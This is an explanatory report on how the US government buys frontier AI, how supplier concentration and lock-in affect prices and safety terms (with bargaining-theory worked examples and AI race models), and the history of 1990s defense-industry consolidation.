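# Government purchasing power and the concentration of frontier AI suppliers

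## How governments buy AI, and how supplier concentration is measured

Government procurement is the purchase of goods and services by public bodies, mostly from private firms. *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper by Eyre, describes the US federal government as the largest single purchaser in the world. The government committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026). Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The most capable models come from a handful of frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level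 of capability available. These developers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Government purchases may entrench these companies, since a firm that wins public business early gains revenue, security approvals and a track record that its rivals lack. Concentration could also affect a government's ability to set safety requirements for its AI suppliers, such as passing certain tests or reporting security incidents. Having few suppliers could make these requirements easier to impose, because the government has fewer firms to inspect and negotiate with, or harder, because it has fewer alternatives if a supplier refuses. Both effects depend on how governments buy AI and on what exactly is concentrated.

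### From a stated need to an award

A federal purchase normally begins when an agency decides what it needs and how to buy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) describes the usual steps. For a new contract worth more than $25,000, the agency posts a solicitation on a public website, stating what it wants to buy, how it will choose between offers and when offers are due. Companies submit offers, and officials evaluate them against the published criteria. The agency then awards the contract, usually to one firm, after determining that the firm is "responsible", meaning fit and able to do the work. Afterwards, officials monitor performance, pay invoices and sometimes modify the contract.

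Some AI purchases don't follow this order. GAO found cases in which vendors added AI features that agencies hadn't asked for. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot with it. Agencies get new capabilities quickly this way, but their contracts may include no terms about AI.

Agencies buy through open competition by default. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires them to let every responsible firm submit an offer unless one of seven exceptions applies. These include urgency, national security and the existence of only one responsible source. In a sole-source award, the agency deals with only one firm and generally has to justify this in writing. The Congressional Research Service calculates that 35 percent of contract dollars in fiscal year 2025 were awarded without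 full and open competition, and the share has stayed between 31 and 38 percent since 2015. For about 73 percent of the money awarded under the exceptions, agencies cited the existence of only one responsible source.

That exception can entrench suppliers because it covers follow-on contracts for highly specialized services or equipment when the agency judges that only the original supplier can deliver them. Agencies also give incumbents short "bridge" contracts when a new competition runs late. A supplier that won its first contract against rivals may therefore keep the work without competing against them again.

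A third route avoids a new competition by using terms that another part of government has already negotiated. GSA maintains the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of approved vendors, products and prices from which agencies can order. GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to it in August 2025, the same month that one-dollar offers brought chatbots to agencies across the government. A schedule saves an agency time but limits what it can ask for. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they bought an AI disaster-planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Under the existing terms, they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

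American states have a similar arrangement called cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. Kim and Kesari (2026) report in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* that more than four out of five state AI contracts in a dataset of over 600 came through a single cooperative program. Pooling can strengthen the states' bargaining position, but if the lead state leaves out a testing clause, dozens of other governments go without one too.

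The Defense Department has a further option, the "other transaction agreement", which sits outside the ordinary procurement regulation. In July 2025 it signed such agreements, each with a ceiling of $200 million, with four leading AI companies. Officials and the supplier negotiate the terms from a blank page. To use one for a prototype, the department must meet at least one of four conditions:

- a "nontraditional" defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part
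- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors
- government and industry share the cost
- a senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances

The department can buy production from the same firm without a new competition if it awarded the prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds. Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

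Congress meant this flexibility partly to attract firms that would not otherwise sell to the military. The "nontraditional" category also includes large firms such as Microsoft, which received $1.7 billion through such agreements between 2021 and 2024. The department can ask for any safety test or reporting duty that the supplier will accept, but it can also leave out protections that a standard contract would have contained. GAO warns of reduced accountability and transparency.

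### Barriers to a new supplier

A developer with a good model may still be unable to sell it to the government. The most visible hurdle is security authorization, the government's approval of a product to handle data of a given sensitivity. The FedRAMP program grants this authorization for cloud services used by federal agencies.

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) opened a fast lane for conversational AI services. To qualify, a service needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It also had to be on the GSA schedule. The first service on the list was ChatGPT Enterprise. These criteria are a sensible way to decide which applications to process first, but they favor suppliers that agencies already want, because an unknown developer has trouble creating demand for a product that agencies cannot yet use. Fast-lane services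 also had an advantage in the next stage, a pilot at the "Moderate" level of sensitivity that ran from November 2025 to March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) accepted submissions only from firms that had passed the previous pilot, from AI services in the fast lane and from a few specialized security tools. It received 14 qualifying submissions. OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorization in April 2026.

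This barrier may be falling. In 2026, FedRAMP (2026) replaced "authorization" with "certification", which has four classes, A to D, and consulted on a route that needs no sponsoring agency. In November it announced the first full Class C certification under its new, more automated process.

Classified work is harder to enter because it requires premises, networks and staff that the government has cleared. A developer whose model runs in ordinary commercial data centers must build cleared facilities or rent space in them. By early 2025, Microsoft's cloud could already run OpenAI's models at every classification level up to Top Secret. A developer without such a partner would have faced years of construction and paperwork before serving its first classified customer.

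Accounting rules also keep some firms away. Defense contracts can require a cost accounting system that no commercial customer would ask for. GAO lists this requirement, along with worries about intellectual property and slow awards, among the reasons technology companies find the Department of Defense an unattractive customer. The burden is lighter for a developer that sells a standard commercial product at a fixed price, since the regulation has simpler procedures for such purchases.

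According to the Congressional Research Service, a "responsible" firm must have a satisfactory performance record, as well as adequate finances, accounting controls, technical skills and facilities. A firm that lacks the money, controls or facilities can still qualify by showing that it can obtain them, but the definition makes no such allowance for the performance record.

Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. A startup may not be able to wait that long for revenue, as a large company can, and the model it first offered will be out of date by the time the contract is awarded.

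### The layers of AI supply

An agency that buys a chatbot usually depends on several companies. A model developer trains the model, and a cloud host runs it on its servers. An integrator builds it into the agency's systems, or a reseller handles the contract and the order. One company can fill more than one of these roles. Google, for example, develops Gemini and also operates a cloud. Agencies can buy from OpenAI directly or through Carahsoft, a reseller that specializes in the public sector.

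The number of suppliers differs by layer. Eyre, writing during the Biden administration, pointed out that many contractors, such as Deloitte and Accenture, market AI services to federal agencies, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the underlying cloud services. Below the cloud layer, Nvidia alone had 80 to 95 percent of the market for designing the necessary chips. An agency could therefore receive ten competing bids that all rely on the same cloud provider and the same chips.

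One cloud can also host models from several rival developers, in which case an agency can replace the model easily but would find it hard to replace the host. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) identifies four points at which a large company could shut out competitors: computing resources, data, access to models and distribution channels. Government purchasing affects distribution most directly, because a place on a procurement schedule or in an approved cloud is itself a distribution channel. Any claim that the AI market is concentrated therefore needs to specify which layer it refers to, such as models or cloud hosting.

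### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists and competition authorities commonly measure concentration, the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales in a market, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In a market where four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The maximum is 10,000, when one firm has the whole market. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight, so the leader here contributes over half of the index with 40 percent of sales.

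When two firms with percentage shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. If the firms with 20 and 10 percent in the example above merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400.

In the United States, a market that scores above 1,800 on the index counts as highly concentrated. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100, although the companies can rebut the presumption. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold from 2,500, where it had been since 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger control with the department, later confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect.

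Five firms of equal size give an index of 2,000, and unequal shares raise it, so any market with five or fewer sellers is highly concentrated by this standard. An industry with such expensive products can easily meet that standard, and meeting it does not prove that customers are paying too much or getting poor terms. The result also depends on how the market is defined. Suppose ten resellers each make a tenth of all AI sales to the government, and all of them sell models from the same two developers in equal amounts. The same sales then give an index of 1,000 for resellers and 5,000 for developers.

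### Monopsony, buyer power and lock-in

The HHI measures concentration only among sellers. The extreme case of buyer concentration is monopsony, a market with only one buyer. A national military comes close to being the only buyer of submarines, but no government comes close for general-purpose AI, because developers also sell to businesses and consumers.

Governments can still have buyer power, the ability to get better terms because losing their business would greatly hurt the seller. This power depends on how much the contract matters to the seller and whether the buyer can turn down the offer. The US Army turned down one proposal, for AI targeting software in a new combat vehicle. The price was about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in license fees for the fleet. Officials told GAO they were looking for cheaper licensing models instead.

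An agency that already relies on a product is in a weaker position, because changing supplier takes money and time and may hurt performance. A buyer is locked in when these switching costs are high enough to keep it with a supplier it would not choose afresh. Cloud companies add to the costs by charging egress fees for moving data out of their systems. Kim and Kesari describe less visible causes of lock-in: employees learn the vendor's system instead of the underlying task, and the agency may have no right to data that a new supplier would need. The state contracts in their dataset averaged seven years in length, which is a long commitment in AI.

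Lock-in can make the HHI misleading. In a market with four developers of equal size, the index is 2,500 and a new customer can choose among all four, but an agency that cannot afford to switch is in practice limited to its current developer.

### Three kinds of safety property

The demands a government might make of its AI suppliers fall into three groups, and the number of suppliers may affect each group differently.

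Tested behavior is how a model responds under defined conditions. When GSA added the three chatbots to its schedule, it said it preferred models that are truthful, accurate and free from ideological bias. A buyer can turn such a preference into a requirement by specifying a test and a passing score. GSA already tests the performance of leading models for USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots. It does this partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

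Developer practice means what the company does, as distinct from how its model responds. For example, FedRAMP's fast-track process requires a guarantee that model information derived from training on a customer's data will not leave that customer's environment without permission. A buyer cannot verify this by questioning the chatbot, so it has to inspect the company's systems or trust the company's word.

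Limits on use restrict what a customer may do with a model. For example, a contract might forbid an agency to use a model for mass surveillance. Legislators can impose such limits, an agency can adopt them for itself, or the supplier can set them. A limit set by the supplier, whether contractual or technical, is called a usage restriction.

Requirements for testing and developer practices apply to the seller, while usage restrictions limit what the buyer can do. A defense ministry may well want stricter security testing and fewer restrictions on its own operations, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage restrictions illustrates. Greater buyer power would help the ministry get both. Someone who sees those restrictions as a safeguard against misuse by the state would consider the stricter testing a gain for safety and the looser restrictions a loss.

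## What bargaining theory predicts for one large buyer and a few sellers

A government agency and an AI developer negotiate over price and terms. Economists commonly analyze such negotiations with a model developed by the mathematician John Nash. Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets without a deal. If the two can create more value together than apart, the difference is the gain from agreeing. In Nash's solution, each side receives the value of its outside option plus a share of this gain. The shares are equal when the two sides have equal bargaining power.

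Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, explains the equal split intuitively: the side with the larger share would lose more if the talks broke down, so it has less reason to be tough. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) give a more formal argument in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. They model two parties who take turns making offers and want to settle because delay makes a deal worth less to them or because the talks might collapse. As these pressures become very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

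### A worked example

Suppose supplier A's model is worth 100 to an agency and supplier B's is worth 90. Each costs 20 to supply, and B would sell at cost rather than lose the sale. Without A, the agency can get a net benefit of 90 − 20 = 70 from B, so 70 is its outside option. A's outside option is zero. A deal between the agency and A creates 100 − 20 = 80, which is 10 more than the agency can get elsewhere. Each side takes 5 of that gain, so A charges 20 + 5 = 25. In general:

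A's price = A's cost + ½ × (value of A's model − A's cost − agency's outside option)

Now suppose the agency already uses A and faces a switching cost of 30 if it moves to B. Its outside option falls to 70 − 30 = 40, the gain from agreeing rises to 40, and A's price becomes 20 + 20 = 40. The agency pays 15 more, even though the two suppliers and their products are the same.

Next, the agency asks for a safety term, such as security tests before each new version. The term costs either supplier 8 and is worth 12 to the agency.

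| | Agency's outside option | Gain from agreeing with A | A's price | A's profit | Agency's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 70 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 75 |
| No switching cost, safety term | 74 | 10 | 33 | 5 | 79 |
| Switching cost of 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Switching cost of 30, safety term | 44 | 40 | 48 | 20 | 64 |

The two sides adopt the term in both cases because it is worth more than it costs. A's price rises by 8, which covers the cost, and the agency is 4 better off. If B left the market and the agency had no alternative, the agency would still get the term. Adding it would raise A's price from 60 to 70, and the two sides would split the net benefit of 4. When the price can adjust, concentration affects what the agency pays but not whether it gets the term.

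The number of suppliers matters less here than the quality of the second-best one. A third supplier whose model is worth 80 would not change any of these prices. More rivals would make B more likely to sell at cost, however, and if B instead insisted on a profit of 10, A could charge 30 rather than 25.

The exact prices depend on how outside options enter the bargain. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticized the habit of treating them as the starting point for the split. They predicted that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would really take it, and their experiment supported this. Under their rule, an equal split of the whole 80 would give the agency 40. B's offer, worth 70, is better, so A has to match it and charges 30. With the switching cost, B's offer is worth only 40 and A charges 60. Lock-in therefore adds 30 to the price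 under this rule, instead of 15. The safety term still adds 8 in each case, and both sides still want it.

### Whether size helps the buyer

The example does not depend on the agency's size. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith proposed in 1952 that large buyers can get lower prices from powerful suppliers, and called this countervailing power. One of his examples was a nationwide grocery chain that obtained discounts from food producers. Other economists disputed the idea from the start, and Snyder (2008) notes in *Countervailing Power* that economists still have no single accepted model of it.

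Several of the explanations Snyder reviews depend on outside options. A large buyer can more credibly threaten to make the product itself. A government could do this by training its own model or, more cheaply, running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A supplier that loses a large order may also struggle to sell the same quantity to other customers. This second explanation fits steel better than AI, because a developer that loses a government contract can use the same servers for businesses that want more computing capacity.

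Large orders may also lower prices by weakening collusion, because each seller has more to gain from undercutting the others. In Snyder (1996), *A Dynamic Theory of Countervailing Power*, a buyer lets unfilled orders build up until the sellers have to agree on a lower price to stop one of them from taking the whole backlog. The strategy works only if the buyer can wait without much harm, which an agency with an urgent operational need can't do.

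The evidence suggests that large buyers need competition among suppliers to get discounts. Snyder cites two studies, of pharmaceuticals and hospital services, in which large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed, and none from monopoly suppliers. A government that buys heavily from a single developer may therefore have less bargaining power than its spending would lead one to expect. Chen (2007), in *Buyer Power*, also warns against treating all buyer power alike, since a monopsonist facing powerless suppliers affects competition quite differently from a large buyer facing large suppliers. A government buying from frontier developers with big commercial businesses is in the second situation.

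### Low first prices and higher later ones

Unlike in the example, suppliers can anticipate the switching cost. Klemperer (2005) describes the result as "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*. Firms charge new customers little because a customer who later finds it expensive to leave will be profitable.

If the example is extended to two contracts and B wins the first, the switching cost protects B at the renewal. B could then charge 30 and make a profit of 10, so it would offer the first contract for as little as 10, half its cost. If A won the first contract instead, it would make a profit of 20 at the renewal. When the agency and A bargain over both contracts together, A charges 10 for the first and 40 for the second. This is buying-in, which means offering a price below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later. The agency still pays 50 in total, the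 same as for two contracts at 25 without a switching cost.

Klemperer finds this exact compensation only in the simplest models. In most others, switching costs raise profits and reduce social welfare, partly because firms concentrate on their existing customers and compete less for their rivals' customers. Klemperer concedes that real markets provide little convincing evidence for this, although limited laboratory evidence supports it. In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that incompatible products usually soften competition and strengthen incumbents. They accept, however, that competition for future locked-in customers can adequately replace ordinary competition and may even be fiercer.

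A low first price followed by a higher one distorts choices even when the total is fair. In Klemperer's example, a printer is sold below cost and its ink is expensive, so buyers choose too good a printer and then use it too little. An agency that gets a chatbot almost free may likewise build it into more of its work than it would at the full price. The early discount also makes up for the later price only if the buyer weighs both contracts. An official responsible for one year's budget sees the saving now and leaves the higher price to a successor.

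Lock-in affects terms as well as prices. Klemperer points out that short-term contracts govern a long relationship unless the seller commits in advance to all future prices and qualities. An agency that leaves safety testing out of its first contract has to negotiate it later, when switching suppliers has become expensive. In the example, the only effect of the delay is that the agency pays 48 instead of 33.

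Where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, early buyers also have a disproportionate influence on which product wins, and Klemperer says that government procurement policy then matters more than usual. But a firm that must charge old and new customers the same price has a reason to keep it high and profit from those who can't leave, which works against entrenchment by giving an entrant room to win new customers with a lower price.

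### When a higher price cannot secure the term

The prediction that concentration affects only the price depends on several conditions, and AI purchases can violate all of them.

A contract term may affect the supplier's whole business. Suppose that to satisfy the agency, A would have to change the model it sells to everyone, at a cost of 50 in lost sales and delayed releases. The term is worth 12 to the agency, so no price would make both sides better off with the term included. If the agency insisted, A would give up the contract, which earns it at most 20. Other customers might benefit from the change, but they are not part of the negotiation. A supplier that sells mainly to governments would lose much less, and an agency is more likely to find one if it has several suppliers to choose from.

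A fixed budget can also keep the term out of the deal. Suppose the agency can spend no more than 35. Without a switching cost, it pays 33 and gets the term as before. With the switching cost, A's price including the term would be 48, which the agency can't pay. Nash's full solution covers such cases by choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. At a price of 35, a deal without the term gives the agency a gain of 21 and A a gain of 15, for a product of 315. With the term, the gains are 33 and 7, for a product of 231, so the two sides leave it out.

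Some parties refuse a term at any price. A developer may regard a usage restriction as a matter of principle, and an agency may object just as firmly to letting a company restrict lawful operations. If A refuses a term that B will supply, the agency does better with B when the term is worth more than 18 to it, or more than 48 if it has to pay the switching cost. A locked-in agency will therefore give up moderately valuable terms that it would change suppliers to get if it had a close substitute.

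The last condition is that the agency can tell whether the supplier has kept its promise. If it can't, A can charge 33, skip the tests and keep the 8 they would have cost, and paying A more does not solve this problem.

### Quality that a contract cannot specify

Contractors can also reduce quality without breaching their contracts. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should hire a contractor and when it should use its own employees. In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but reduces quality by *b*(*e*), and effort *i* into improving quality, which raises it by *β*(*i*). The contract is too vague to rule out either change.

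A private contractor can cut costs without asking permission. To be paid for better quality, however, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and an equal split leaves it with half the benefit. It therefore chooses the two efforts to maximize

*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

whereas society would want to maximize

*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

The contractor cuts costs too much because its payoff leaves out *b*(*e*), the damage from cost cutting, and it improves quality too little because it gets only ½ of the gain. A public employee needs the government's permission for both changes, so the damage from cost cutting is part of the negotiation. However, an employee whom the government can easily replace has little incentive to innovate. Contracting out works well when cost cutting does little harm or when quality innovation matters a lot.

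Hart and colleagues thought private suppliers were well suited to making weapons because a contract can specify precisely how a weapon must perform. They reached the opposite conclusion about the armed forces. A private owner of nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid more, and the government could do nothing until the owner clearly broke the contract.

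Tested model behavior resembles weapon performance because the buyer can specify a test and a passing score, although passing shows only how the model behaves under the tested conditions. Developer practices, such as how carefully staff investigate a strange result before a release, are closer to the training of prison guards, which is the paper's main example. ESMOR, a private company, ran a detention center for the US immigration service, where a riot broke out in June 1995. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but ESMOR found it could comply by hiring people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It also violated the training requirements, and the immigration service did not do what it could to enforce them.

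ESMOR had won the contract by significantly underbidding a competitor, partly by assuming lower wages. Competition on price can therefore encourage cuts that the buyer cannot see. Competition helps when buyers can judge quality and switch suppliers, as Hart and colleagues expect parents to do with schools.

### The case for few sellers

Beyond its effect on a single contract, the number of sellers may also affect how carefully developers behave toward everyone. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gave an early account of how competitive pressure may lead developers to neglect safety research and release dangerous capabilities sooner. It also argued that a firm with less fear of losing customers to a rival can take more time, and that a regulator can monitor a few developers more easily than many.

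Later models support the concern about competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms moves resources toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

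*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a similar race with illustrative numbers. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. It gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the damage from a catastrophe. With two developers, each uses 11 percent of its computing power for this research. With three, each uses 50 percent, and with four or five, each uses 95 percent, the most the model allows. Because Gan set the strength of the contest so that three developers would choose 50 percent, these figures show how the mechanism works and do not measure real companies.

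Gan's results also suggest a limit to what purchasing can achieve. When one of three developers slows down almost completely, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent, and risk falls by 27 percent of the amount that a rule for all three would achieve. A contract that restrains a single supplier could have a similarly small effect. Requiring safety work from every developer does more, but developers respond by racing harder. Raising the share of computing power for safety from 5 to 25 percent cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while research on capabilities rises to 75 percent.

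A small group of firms may also find it easier to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes two profit-maximizing firms that can race or pause at any time. Both pause without government intervention when they are level with each other and not too far beyond what is safe. Secrecy weakens this restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop, and poor information about rivals leads to a war of attrition.

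A monopolist can still release a model too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a single developer releases a model at the right time for society only if the harm to others, divided by the firm's own liability, equals the benefit to consumers, divided by the firm's profit. If a disaster would cause losses of 100 and the firm would bear 20 of them, the harm to others is 80, or four times the firm's liability. A firm that expects a profit of 10 would then have the right incentive only if consumers gained 40. If they gained less, it would release the model too early.

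### The case against few sellers

Vipra and Korinek also explain how concentration could make AI less safe. Monopoly profits give a developer the money to build more powerful models sooner, and a dominant developer can use its buying power to secure scarce chips and talent. It has less reason to invest in quality, including privacy safeguards, when customers can't easily leave. If much of the economy relies on one model, a single flaw can affect all of those users at once, and the developer can cause great damage by withdrawing access.

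These arguments are about how a developer uses its extra profit. A developer with a profit of 20 can afford more safety work than one with a profit of 5, but it can also spend the money on capabilities or pay it to shareholders. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues exclude payments to shareholders by assuming that a firm's resources go to either speed or safety.

Competition can improve some kinds of safety because customers notice when a product fails. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this applies to many types of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. For example, a developer whose chatbot invents refund policies loses business. But the paper also finds that developers neglect research on catastrophic risks, so competition may make an office assistant reliable without making it harder to misuse for an attack.

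Choi and colleagues model how lock-in affects a race between two developers, each of which can release a model now or test it first. An early release wins a larger share of the market, partly because switching costs keep customers with the first supplier. The larger this advantage, the more likely both developers are to release too early. They also rush more when their technologies are similar, because both are then more likely to turn out safe, which makes a head start more valuable. Developers can also release too late if each waits to learn from the other's release. A government contract that is hard to leave increases the reward for being first, so an agency can encourage developers to rush even if its own contract requires testing.

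Political influence is harder to model. Vipra and Korinek expect concentrated developers with much at stake to lobby more and to favor rules that are expensive for smaller rivals to follow. A few firms may in principle be easy to inspect, but they know more about their models than inspectors do and can influence what inspectors are allowed to ask. Competition may not prevent this influence. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that racing itself increases lobbying for deregulation.

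Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to new entrants while regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with enforceable safety standards. They proposed this because they expected the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. That has not happened so far. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, describes the market for frontier models as fragmented when measured by usage. Their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), treats the market tipping toward one firm as a future risk. The bargaining problem does not depend on their original forecast, because a government can be locked in to one supplier even in a market with many.

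### Observations that would separate the two views

The most direct test is to track how an agency's contract changes when it loses alternative suppliers. If the worked example is right, the agency pays more at the next renewal but keeps its safety terms. If concentration also weakens the state's demands, the agency pays more and some of those terms are dropped or become vaguer. Comparing different agencies at one time could mislead, because agencies with the most sensitive work tend to have few eligible suppliers and also demand the strictest security. Following the same agency before and after a supplier enters or leaves avoids much of this problem.

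Even a dominant supplier should accept a requirement that costs little to meet and that a test can verify, so its acceptance is weak evidence that concentration is harmless. Requirements that would change the commercial product, or that one side rejects on principle, are better tests of whether concentration matters. When a supplier refuses one of these, the agency may switch suppliers at a tolerable cost, pay more, drop the demand or try to force the supplier to comply. If agencies with good substitutes usually switch and those without them usually drop the demand, the number of suppliers affects safety as well as price.

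For promises that are hard to verify, the relevant evidence is what agencies do after they discover a breach. An agency that depends on one supplier may renew the contract anyway. But in the ESMOR case, officials failed to enforce a contract even though the supplier had a competitor, so the useful comparison is how often agencies impose penalties when they have a good alternative and when they don't.

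Testing the claim that profits pay for safety requires data from the developers. If the claim is true, developers with higher margins should spend a larger share of their resources on safety, and that share should fall when a strong rival enters the market. If developers instead spend the extra money on faster development or lobbying, high margins would not help a government that wants safer models.

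## Defense consolidation: the history and the statistical studies

The US defense industry is the best-documented case of a government losing most of its large suppliers within a few years. The number of aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The five that remained were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. A prime contractor holds the contract with the government and hires the subcontractors. Tens of thousands of smaller companies are also prime contractors, so the figure describes only the largest firms.

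Because the government openly encouraged these mergers, the case is often cited as proof that government buying concentrates markets. Economists can also use contract records from the period to estimate how the mergers affected the terms the government got.

### From 51 prime contractors to five

Defense spending began to fall in the second half of the 1980s. It dropped 17 percent under President George H. W. Bush, and Congress granted President Clinton a further real cut of almost 8 percent for fiscal year 1994, as Mullins (2025) recounts in *The Myths of the Last Supper*.

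In 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 industry leaders to dinner. Perry showed them a graph with more companies than the shrinking budget could support. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged them to merge. The Defense Department would not choose who merged with whom, but it would reimburse some of the restructuring costs. Because mergers led to layoffs, the policy became known as "payoffs for layoffs". Norman Augustine, the head of Martin Marietta, who attended, named the dinner the Last Supper.

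Several large mergers followed. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon acquired Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman then tried to combine, but the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, challenged the deal, and the companies abandoned it in July 1998.

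The Department of Defense also counted the US suppliers of particular kinds of weapons and equipment:

| Category | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

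With launch vehicles and strategic missiles included, the counts total 62 in 1990, 31 in 1998 and 25 in 2020, so more than four-fifths of the decline had happened by 1998. A law firm's commentary, Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Signals Increased Scrutiny of Gov Con M&A* (2022), makes a similar point about the headline figure, which fell from 51 to 5 between 1993 and 2000. The department's own report concedes that little has changed since among the major prime contractors. The commentary also faults the report for ignoring what the government may have gained from a more efficient industry.

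### Whether the dinner caused the mergers

Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of defense, argues that the industry would have consolidated even without the dinner. Much of the decline in the number of suppliers came earlier. According to a 1989 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the number of companies supplying goods to the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987. By 1989, the four largest firms in each field held 97 percent of the fighter aircraft business and 99 percent of the nuclear submarine business.

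The military buildup under President Reagan had hidden this weakness. As foreign competition and recession reduced commercial orders, manufacturers came to rely on military ones. The military's share of aircraft production rose from 43 percent in 1977 to 66 percent in 1985. In shipbuilding, the government ended a subsidy that had helped American yards compete for commercial orders, and by 1985 the military accounted for 93 percent of construction and repair work. These firms had little other business when the defense budget shrank.

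Perry's message also had a precedent in 1992, when Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told defense executives that mergers were inevitable and that the department would not pick the winners. Perry went further by encouraging mergers and supporting them with money.

Mullins also relies on two statistical studies. Nayantara Hensel found that defense mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked defense spending. Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield built on this work and concluded that consolidation would have happened with or without the department's explicit approval.

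This evidence counts more against the dinner as a cause of consolidation than against budget cuts. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 study that found $10 billion to $11 billion of defense mergers and acquisitions a year during spending downturns, compared with $4.5 billion a year when spending grew after the September 11 attacks. In the 1990s, a merger boom across the economy coincided with deep defense cuts, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies within Industrial Sectors* (Hunter, Sanders and Huitink, 2018) treats the question as open. Mullins accepts that the policy may have accelerated consolidation and helped some mergers escape antitrust challenges they deserved.

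### Why new suppliers did not appear

The mergers do not explain why the number of suppliers stayed low afterwards. Defense budgets grew rapidly for nearly a decade after 2001. In most industries, that much new money would attract new firms, but none of the categories in the table had more suppliers in 2020 than in 1998. This lack of recovery is stronger evidence than the dinner that procurement concentrates markets, because the obstacles to entry come largely from what the government buys and how it buys it.

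Some of these obstacles are physical. The Heritage Foundation (2022) points out that a shipyard able to build submarines costs billions of dollars. It also lists the cost of complying with defense rules and the expertise a firm needs to deal with the contracting bureaucracy. Mullins adds that the government withholds sensitive information that an outsider would need to compete.

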